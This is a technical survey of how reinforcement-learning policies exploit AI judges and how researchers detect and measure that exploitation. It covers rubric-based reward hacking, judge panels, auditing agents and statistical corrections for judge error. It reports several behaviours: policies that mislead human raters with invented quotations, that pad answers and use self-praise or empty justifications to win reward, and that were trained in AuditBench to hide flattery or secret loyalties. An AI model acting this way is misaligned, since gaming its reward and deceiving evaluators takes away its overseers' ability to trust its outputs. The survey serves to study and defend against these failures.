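Accuracy barely improved in any of the three experiments. The trained policies invented more convincing quotations and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and incorrect ones often passed every test the raters wrote. The raters worked at least as long on the trained policies' answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

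Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the study's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. In the story experiments, the policy received only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000, and the reward model was given none of the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so a persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn a reward.

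When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems in one of the story experiments, accuracy rose along with the reward, but they had also switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. When they shortened the stories again in this setup, accuracy was lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result. The original team replied that shortening inputs is common in practice, and that real raters also lack the time to check long documents.

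The critics didn't repeat the human ratings, and they examined the programming experiment less thoroughly. The story experiments are now weak evidence that ordinary training produces misleading policies, but they are still good evidence that people in a hurry can approve most of a policy's wrong answers when the arguments are convincing.

Raters' mistakes complicate any attempt to validate a gold-standard judge by its agreement with people. A judge that correctly flagged an invented quotation would score lower on agreement if the raters had missed it. A judge trained to imitate those raters would agree with them more but could miss the same errors. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using correct answers that several people had established without a time limit.

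For open-ended work, the closest equivalent is a group of experts with enough time. The *EuroExec* experts spent about five hours on the six answers to each question and still often disagreed about their order. Groups of experts agreed much more. The ten harshest and the ten most lenient graders produced nearly the same ranking of the six models, except that the harshest graders' ratings were too close to separate the top two. A gold-standard judge's ranking of policies should therefore be compared with the combined ratings of many such experts, because one expert's verdict on one answer is too noisy to show whether the judge or the expert is wrong.

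## Does a panel of judges do better than one?

In *EuroExec*, groups of experts ranked models much more consistently than single experts did. A group of model judges might improve on a single judge in the same way. A reference panel is a set of strong judges from different developers, and researchers use its combined verdict only for evaluation. Panels usually beat their average member, but they seldom beat their best member by much, because language models make many of the same mistakes.

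### A panel checks a weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a list of weighted criteria, such as listing at least three symptoms. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the policy's reward was the weighted share marked as met.

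In both medicine and science, one policy trained against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another against a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then marked the same answers against the same criteria. On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed with it on 92% in both subjects.

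The exploitation rate measures how much of the credit a policy has just gained is undeserved. Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. The new credit is wrong if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet the criterion. Then

exploitation rate = weight of wrong new credits / weight of all new credits

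Here is a made-up example for a question about a child's fever:

| Criterion | Weight | Training judge, before → now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends fluids | 3 | Not met → met | 3 of 3 |
| Lists at least three warning signs | 5 | Not met → met | 0 of 3 |
| Says when to see a doctor, and why | 2 | Not met → met | 1 of 3 |
| Gives the normal temperature range | 4 | Met → met | 0 of 3 |

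The new credits have a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the credit for warning signs, which has a weight of 5, so the rate is 50%. The temperature criterion doesn't count because the judge had already credited it at the previous checkpoint. If a majority were enough to reject a credit, the one for seeing a doctor would also be rejected, and the rate would be 70%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
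|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Larger policies did no better. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained 14B and 32B policies against GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rise in the rate is better evidence of exploitation than its level. A policy that has stopped learning still words its answers differently at each checkpoint, so the judge's ordinary errors fall on different criteria and look like new credits. A rate of 15 to 21% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy exploited gpt-oss-120b. Part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini could also have happened without exploitation, since the share of wrong credits grows if real improvements become rare while the judge makes errors as often as before.

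HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, gives some independent support. GPT-4.1 graded the medical policies on it. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, improved from 0.214 before training to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain but still scored higher than the untrained policy. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b reached 0.319 at step 350 and scored 0.316 at step 450.

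#### One strong judge found the same pattern

A single gold-standard judge can also detect this kind of divergence. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on similar medical criteria with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard. The gold-standard score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%.

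One argument is that a fixed bias in the gold-standard judge can't explain the peak in the score curve. A judge that is always 5 points too harsh lowers the whole curve by 5 points and leaves the peak where it was. The argument fails if the judge's errors change as the policy changes, for example because the policy has learned a trick that works on one judge but not on the other. Using a panel makes it less likely that one judge's quirks explain the result, but the panel's errors could still change with the policy.

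### How well the panel matched experts

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject. They scored the judges by macro-F1, on which 100 is perfect. The F1 for "met" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of truly met criteria that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages this with the F1 for "not met" verdicts.

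| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The unanimous panel matched the experts about as well as each of its members did, and about as well as gpt-oss-120b did. These figures support trusting the panel over GPT-4o-mini, but not over gpt-oss-120b. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their exploitation rates as a lower bound on the hacking that people would find. That is doubtful for gpt-oss-120b, because the experts might often side with it when it disagrees with the panel.

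The three judges on the panel probably share most of their errors. Each matched the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, but if each were wrong on about 20% of criteria, independently of the others, any two would agree on only 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). The comparison is rough, because the agreement and error rates come from tests on different answers, and an expert's mistake counts as an error for all three judges.

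### When the criteria are at fault

A panel can't reveal a flaw in the criteria if every member has to apply them. To look for such flaws, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three models compare the untrained medical policy with the one trained against gpt-oss-120b. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they didn't.

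These are the average ratings from the judges without the criteria, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only about 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The policy therefore scored higher by adding material. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. Even a perfectly accurate judge would have rewarded each relevant addition, so a stronger judge doesn't correct for flawed criteria.

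Using a stronger judge did reduce the drop in ratings. The medical policy's overall rating fell by 0.95 points after training against gpt-oss-120b, compared with 2.26 after training against GPT-4o-mini. In science, the drops were 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

The judges without the criteria weren't neutral, however, because they were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. No people compared the two policies, so we don't know how many doctors or patients would also prefer the untrained one. The experiment does show that three frontier models can agree on a verdict and then agree on nearly the opposite when the question changes.

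### The self-internalization gap

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no judge. They put the criteria in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each prompt. They then calculated the average log-probability of each token in those answers twice, once with the criteria in the instructions and once with only the question. The self-internalization gap is

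gap = average log-probability without the criteria − average log-probability with them

Suppose the averages are −1.4 without the criteria and −0.8 with them, a gap of −0.6. If training raises the average without the criteria to −1.1 and leaves the other unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.3. The policy's ordinary answers have become more like the ones it writes when it can see the criteria.

The answers a policy writes when it can see the criteria make a good target. Even the untrained medical policy got a panel score of 0.75 when it could see the criteria, compared with 0.25 when it couldn't. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini never got above 0.38 without seeing them. If a policy learns to exploit its judge instead of meeting the criteria, the gap between its answers with and without the criteria should stop closing.

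In each of the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop.

The check still relies on the criteria, so a policy that pads its answers to satisfy bad criteria would also close the gap. The check also requires access to the policy's token probabilities, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once.

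### Which errors a panel removes

Suppose three judges are each wrong about 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority is wrong is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

If the judges always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, just like a single judge. Real panels fall in between. The middle column below assumes the judges share a verdict 39% of the time and decide independently otherwise, which gives their errors a correlation of 0.39.

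| Rule and error | Independent | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accepts a bad answer | 10.4% | 14.1% | 20% |
| Majority rejects a good answer | 10.4% | 14.1% | 20% |
| All three accept a bad answer | 0.8% | 8.3% | 20% |
| At least one rejects a good answer | 48.8% | 37.6% | 20% |

Requiring every judge to accept an answer keeps out more bad answers but rejects many good ones, so it suits a researcher who wants to be sure that an accepted answer is good. A majority vote makes more sense when both kinds of error matter equally. Mahmoud and colleagues called a credit wrong only when every judge rejected the answer. If the judges' errors were independent, this rule would almost never call a deserved credit wrong, but it would miss about half of the undeserved ones. If their errors are correlated, it calls deserved credits wrong more often.

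Adding judges helps only up to a point. In the middle column's model, all the judges wrongly accept the same 7.8% of bad answers, so a panel of any size would accept at least that share under either rule.

#### Nine judges with about two votes

The correlation of 0.39 comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one most often chosen by 100 people. If n judges have an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

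effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

For nine judges and a correlation φ of 0.391, this is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The nine-judge panel was 72.0% accurate, compared with about 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best one. The best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two similar datasets and a set of preference comparisons. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would be unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such items.

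These figures may exaggerate the problem for clearer tasks. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and some of the panel's apparent errors on those items may be reasonable readings. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes, a slight improvement.

Choosing judges from different developers helped little. The error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same family and 0.39 between models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kim and colleagues had also found that models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer.

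Asking one judge several times is even less useful. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on LLMBar, a benchmark designed to mislead judges. A single vote from Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time, and a majority of five of its votes was right 48.2%. Errors in repeated votes from Qwen3 judges had a correlation of at least 0.94.

#### The case for a small panel

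A panel's best member often does as well as the whole panel, but a researcher needs an answer key to know which member that is. Without an answer key, a panel is a sensible protection against picking a bad judge, and it also dilutes favouritism. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the Qwen judge preferred its own family's answers by 7.6 percentage points. If the other two judges on a panel of three were neutral, the panel's average preference would be about 2.5 points.

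Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured the bias of groups of up to five judges on sentiment and toxicity ratings, and the largest reduction always came from adding a second judge. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, juries that took the median score of three or four judges didn't reliably beat the most accurate single judge on any of seven datasets.

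The errors that averaging removes are usually the ones that harm training less. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can learn to trigger may stop it or make it collapse. In one of those studies, a policy reached 72% accuracy on maths problems when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 76% when they reversed none. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word reduced accuracy from 86% to below 1%. A panel would not prevent this if all its members accepted that word.

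### Training against a panel

A policy can also learn to exploit a panel if the panel supplies the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 policy on grade-school maths problems. Four models, including the policy itself, estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the reward was the average log of those probabilities. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the panel's reward kept rising, just as it had with a single judge.

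The researchers read solutions from late in the single-judge run and found empty justifications, such as a claim that the answer was the only logical conclusion. The policy trained against the panel settled on similar templates that most of the judges accepted. Telling a single judge the true answer on 1% of prompts largely prevented the collapse.

Averaging the judges' scores may work poorly here, because a policy can raise the average without scoring well with every judge. Requiring a unanimous vote isn't safe either, since the unanimous panel in Zhou's hidden-anchor study still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

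### Judges with planted biases

Researchers usually have to infer that a policy is exploiting its judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty by planting a known bias in the reward. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against its criteria. Another copy checks for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and adds 0.5 to the score if the feature is present. An answer worth 0.6 that praises itself therefore gets 1.1 and beats a plain answer worth 0.9.

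The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in eight such settings, with four biases and two datasets. In six of them, the policy learned to exploit the bias, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the favoured feature was already common in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, for example, the policy began exploiting the bias towards certain words at step 116 and the bias towards self-praise, which was rarer in good answers, at step 478.

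The damage showed up on only some benchmarks, so a researcher who relied on Arena-Hard alone would have missed it. After training on instruction-following tasks with the self-praise bias, the policy's score on a strict test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. Its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, about the same as the untrained policy's 10.3.

The planted bias is known exactly, but the "clean" score comes from a language model with its own flaws. A fixed bonus for one obvious feature is probably also easier to detect than a real judge's many overlapping preferences.

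### Auditing agents

Planting a bias lets researchers test methods for detecting exploitation. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training records for the step at which exploitation began. It had access to the prompts, criteria, answers and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compared early and late answers, proposed a shortcut the policy might have learned, counted how often the shortcut appeared, and narrowed down when its frequency began to rise sharply.

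Across the six runs with exploitation, the best version of the agent was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six, probably because a stylistic habit looks harmless until compared with earlier answers. Because this comparison included only runs with exploitation, it doesn't measure the agent's false alarm rate.

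Auditors do much worse when a model hides its behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool.

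If investigations were independent and each had a 58% chance of finding the behaviour, at least one of three would find it 93% of the time. But repeated audits, like panels of judges, miss some of the same things. Using chat alone, the auditing agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Most policies that exploit a judge haven't been trained to conceal it, so their exploits may be easier to find.

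Auditors can also check a judge before training. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, about 5% of what a training run uses, to estimate which of a judge's flaws the policy would exploit first. In four further runs, they blocked one flaw with a simple rule and predicted which of the remaining flaws the policy would exploit first. Three of the four predictions were right. The method covers only flaws that the auditor has already listed, so it would have missed a trick as unusual as inventing a platform rule.

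### Reading the highest-scoring answers

People often discover new tricks by reading the answers, as Liu and colleagues did. How many they need to read depends heavily on which answers they choose. If a trick appears in a share p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a policy uses a trick in 2% of its answers, but in 20% of its highest-scoring ones. Reading 100 random answers would give an 87% chance of seeing the trick, while reading only ten of the highest-scoring answers would give an 89% chance.

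Answers on which the training judge and the panel disagree are also worth reading, but they aren't enough, because a trick that fools every judge causes no disagreement. Readers most easily catch obvious tricks, such as a false claim of authority or the same opening line in every story. They are much more likely to miss a wrong number in a plausible solution unless they solve the problem themselves.

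## What does the setup cost, and how many human labels does it still need?

A person can read a few dozen answers in an afternoon, but measuring a judge's error rate can take hundreds of human labels. The setup also needs verdicts from the gold-standard judge and computing time for each training run. Of the three, the verdicts usually cost the least, unless the gold-standard judge also supplies the reward.

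### The price of a verdict

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour, which came to about $300 per 1,000 comparisons. Their simulated raters cost $6 per 1,000 for training labels, one-fiftieth as much, and $12 per 1,000 for evaluation. Collecting human preferences for training cost $3,000 once, but each human evaluation of a policy on 805 instructions cost another $242. At those prices, scoring twelve checkpoints of one run would have cost about $2,900 with people and $116 with simulated raters.

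The 100,000 GPT-4 judgments in *JudgeLM* (2023) cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. By Lambert's 2026 estimates, a human label now costs at least 100 times as much as one from a frontier model.

The price of a verdict depends partly on how much the judge writes. The 8B reasoning judges that Liu and colleagues trained wrote 23 times as many thinking tokens at high effort as at low effort. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) stopped using a fourth commercial judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it was too expensive.

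Using a weaker judge is sometimes cheaper than using a frontier one. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested judges on finding the best few items in a set by comparing pairs. A frontier judge found all of them for about $0.42, but finding most of them cost less with a weaker judge and a statistical correction for its bias. Without the correction, choosing the comparisons more cleverly raised the share of top items found only from 50% to 51%.

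### A strong judge inside the training loop

One full training run by Liu and colleagues used 64 A100 GPUs for about 120 hours, or about 7,680 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $15,000. Half of the GPUs ran the reasoning judge, so the judge would account for about $7,500 of that, even though it has only 4 or 8 billion parameters.

The gold-standard judge is much larger than the weaker judge, but it scores far fewer answers. The table shows how many verdicts each job needs in a study of this size, assuming twelve scored checkpoints per run and half a cent per verdict.

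| Job | Verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling the proxy judges' training data | 164,000 | $820 |
| Scoring twelve checkpoints of one run | 12,000 | $60 |
| Rewarding the policy throughout one run | 1.2 to 9.8 million | $6,000 to $49,000 |

The last row is a range because the batch size of 1,024 could mean 1,024 answers or 1,024 prompts with eight answers each. Either way, a strong judge is affordable for labelling and scoring but expensive as a source of reward. The same 164,000 labels can train every proxy judge, whereas using the strong judge for reward requires new verdicts in each run because the policy writes new answers. A slow judge also leaves the policy's GPUs idle during training, since a step can't finish until the judge has scored every answer, while labelling can run overnight.

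Pairwise judging takes even more compute, because a group of n answers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Going from eight answers to sixteen raises the number of pairs from 28 to 120. Liu and colleagues found a sixfold slowdown for groups of eight, which would turn a 120-hour run into a 30-day one, so they tested pairwise judges only on a small scale. Online DPO avoids most of this extra compute because it compares only two answers to each prompt.

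### Correcting for the judge's errors

Cheap verdicts are more useful if researchers know how often they are wrong. For accept-or-reject verdicts, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend a correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that Rogan and Gladen proposed in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

Let p be the true share of good answers. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of bad answers that it accepts. The judge's overall acceptance rate, q, combines the two:

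q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

Subtracting FPR from both sides gives q − FPR = p × (TPR − FPR), so

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose TPR is 0.9, FPR is 0.2 and the judge accepts 62% of a policy's answers. Then p = (0.62 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.60, so 600 of every 1,000 answers are good. The judge accepts 540 of those and 80 of the 400 bad ones, for a total of 620, which matches the 62% acceptance rate.

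The raw rate looks nearly right here only because p happens to be near two-thirds, where the two kinds of error cancel out. It would be too high for a worse policy and too low for a better one. With the same judge, a policy with 30% good answers would get a raw rate of 41%, and one with 90% would get 83%.

Researchers estimate TPR and FPR from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper made similar comments. A model classified 65,704 pairs of comments, but its error rates (a TPR of 0.871 and an FPR of 0.032) came from only 164 labelled pairs. This saves a lot of labelling, but it assumes the same error rates apply to all 65,704 pairs.

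#### How precise the corrected estimate is

The corrected estimate inherits the uncertainty in the error rates. If people have labelled m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones, and the judge has scored n others, its variance is about

[q(1 − q)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

Judge verdicts are cheap, so n can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The other two terms depend on the human labels, so more verdicts don't shrink them. In the example, with 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled, the 95% interval for p is about 53% to 67%.

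Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. But the estimated share of good answers in that example is zero, and the interval is narrow partly because a share can't be negative. At p = 0.60, an interval that narrow takes about 360 labels.

Dividing the human labels well between good and bad answers can reduce how many are needed. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each to get rough error rates, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind contributes more uncertainty.

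### When training changes the error rates

Suppose the policy learns to exploit the judge, and FPR rises from 0.2 to 0.5 while TPR stays at 0.9. If the judge still accepts 62% of the answers, then

p = (0.62 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.30

The share of good answers has halved, but a researcher who reused the old error rates would still report 60%. A false-positive rate of 0.5 is realistic, since even the best judge in Haosen Wang's maths experiments ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

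Researchers need to measure the judge's error rates again for each policy. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the human labels come from a different set of answers, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good. Training against a judge tends to break that condition, because it favours the bad answers that the judge accepts.

Reusing one policy's judge error rates for another can put the two policies in the wrong order. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers from either policy, but accepts 20% of policy A's bad answers and 50% of policy B's. Overall, it accepts 62% of A's answers and 65% of B's. Using A's error rates for both gives an estimate of 60% good answers for A and 64% for B. Using B's own error rates lowers its estimate to 37.5%.

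*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal like this in real data. Two judges assessed exam answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Subject and judge | On Gemma's answers | On Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
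| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. Neither model was trained against these judges, so differences this large can arise even without reward hacking.

The problem is worst with weak judges, because the correction divides any mismatch in the error rates by TPR − FPR. The same mismatch produces about four times as much error when that difference is 0.18 as when it is 0.67. In some of Fiedler's simulations, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

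In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), two model judges estimated the share of wrong labels in part of an image benchmark. Their estimates ranged from 42% to 87% when corrected with error rates from other sets of images. When the error rates were instead measured against human labels for the benchmark itself, the corrected estimate was 48%.

Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between models with its confidence interval. This check is useful for gold-standard experiments because equal error rates shrink the gap between two policies but keep them in the right order. However, it needs many labels. Even with 100 good and 100 bad answers labelled for each policy, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2 give an interval of about ±0.14 for the difference, so an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the judge treats the policies alike.

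### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to label each policy's answers anyway, there is a better way to use the labels. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's average over many answers. It then adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on a small random sample:

estimate = average judge verdict on N answers + average of (human − judge) on n answers

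Suppose the judge accepts 62% of 10,000 answers from a policy that has learned to exploit it. People then label another 200 answers, chosen at random. The judge accepts 124 of these (62%), but people accept only 60 (30%). Subtracting this 32-point difference from the judge's 62% on the 10,000 answers gives an estimated human acceptance rate of 30%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the judge is. A good judge makes it more precise. The variance is

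Var(judge)/N + Var(judge − human)/n

With many judge verdicts, the first term is close to zero. The second is small if the judge and people usually agree, because their differences then vary less than the human verdicts. With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the human verdicts, which makes the estimate worse than the plain human average. A tuned version avoids this by taking a weighted average of the two that gives the human average more weight when the judge is less informative.

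The next table compares all three methods on the running example, with 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers and unlimited judge verdicts. It shows the standard error, in percentage points, of the estimated share of good answers.

| Method | Before training (FPR 0.2, p = 0.60) | After training (FPR 0.5, p = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the human labels alone | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Correction formula | 3.5 | 7.9 |
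| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Before training, the correction formula is no better than ignoring the judge, and after training it is much worse. It uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and ignores their direct evidence about the share of good answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found in simulations that prediction-powered inference had the largest advantage when judges were poor.

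Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on outputs from the policy being evaluated. The correction formula is still useful with labels on other outputs if there is good reason to think the judge's error rates also apply to this policy.

### The factor-of-two limit

The table also shows how little the judge helps once a policy has learned to exploit it. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much any judge can help in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. The answer depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones:

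ρ² = (TPR − FPR)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

With tuned prediction-powered inference and unlimited judge verdicts, each human label gives as much precision as 1/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. In the running example, that factor is 2.0 before training and 1.17 afterwards.

Their main theorem concerns a judge that is no better than the policy it evaluates. Let A be the share of answers on which the judge's verdict matches the human one. If the verdicts are accept-or-reject and 0.5 ≤ A ≤ p, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. This limit holds for every unbiased method that has human labels for a random sample of answers and treats the judge as a black box.

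An example shows why the limit is so low. Suppose 900 of a policy's 1,000 answers are good, and the judge is right about 900 of the 1,000. At best, the judge catches all 100 bad answers and makes its 100 mistakes on good ones. It then rejects 200 answers, half of which are good, so a rejected answer is as likely to be good as bad. With this judge's help, each human label is worth at most 1.8 labels used without it. The proof implies that when the judge is right as often as the policy, the maximum is 2p, where p is the share of the policy's answers that are good, so it approaches two only as the policy becomes perfect.

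High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A judge that accepts everything agrees with people on 90% of this policy's answers, but its verdicts contain no information.

#### When a stronger judge escapes the limit

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer errors than the policy. If at least half of the policy's answers are good and the judge's error rate is ε times the policy's, each human label is worth at most 2/ε labels without the judge. Before training in the running example, 40% of the policy's answers are bad and the judge is wrong on 14% of all answers, so ε is 0.35 and the limit is 5.7, although the actual factor is only 2.0.

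Gold-standard judges are usually much stronger than the policies they score, so the factor-of-two limit will often not apply. Dorner and colleagues mention two other possible exceptions, which are tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one and tasks with enough data to train a specialised judge.

But a judge may save few labels even when the limit doesn't apply. In the example, the theorem doesn't apply after training because fewer than half of the answers are good, yet the judge saves only about a seventh of the human labels. For open-ended requests, the saving can be small even without reward hacking. A judge that agrees with people on 65% of comparisons, about the level in *AlpacaFarm*, would save roughly 9% of the labels needed to estimate a win rate of 55%, if it errs equally often in both directions.

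Dorner and colleagues used real verdicts to calculate the largest factor by which a judge could reduce the number of human labels needed. On multiple-choice exam questions, with the judge's own answers as the answer key, the factor stayed below two even when GPT-4 evaluated the weaker Llama 3 70B. It exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On a chatbot benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, it was always below two.

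Using the judge's probabilities instead of accept-or-reject verdicts helped a little. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of two when judging Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so newer judges may do better on the same questions, but the theorem still applies to any judge no better than the policy it evaluates.

### Setting bounds on the judge's errors

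Most of the human labels go towards learning how often the judge is wrong. Suppose a researcher has 200 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts on the policy before training. This data would be worth about 5,200 human labels if the researcher knew the judge's true and false positive rates exactly, but it is worth about 400 if the researcher has to estimate them.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar et al., 2026) proposes a method between these extremes that requires only a range for each error rate. It chooses the values of p, TPR and FPR that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping TPR and FPR within their ranges. The ranges prevent the estimate from relying on implausible error rates when there are few human labels.

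The researchers use the human labels to calculate a range for each error rate that should contain the true value with 75% probability, treating all values as equally likely beforehand. If the judge accepts 8 of 40 bad answers, the range for its false positive rate (FPR) is about 0.14 to 0.29. If it accepts 80 of 400, the range narrows to about 0.18 to 0.22.

The researchers tested the method by estimating a toxicity classifier's error rate and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with the best methods that treat all answers alike. They also tried grouping answers by the judge's confidence and using separate error rates for each group. This reduced the squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce. Squared error is usually inversely proportional to the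 number of labels, so these maximum gains are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels.

The factor-of-two theorem doesn't rule out such gains, because it covers only unbiased methods and this one allows some bias. If fixed bounds exclude the true error rates, collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. A mistake about FPR also matters more when more of the answers are bad. Bounds measured before training would therefore be especially misleading for a policy that has learned to exploit its judge, so researchers still need fresh labels for each policy.

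#### Using several judges and no human labels

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) estimates the error rates from disagreements between several imperfect labellers, without any human labels. In one test, the comparison method used 500 human labels.

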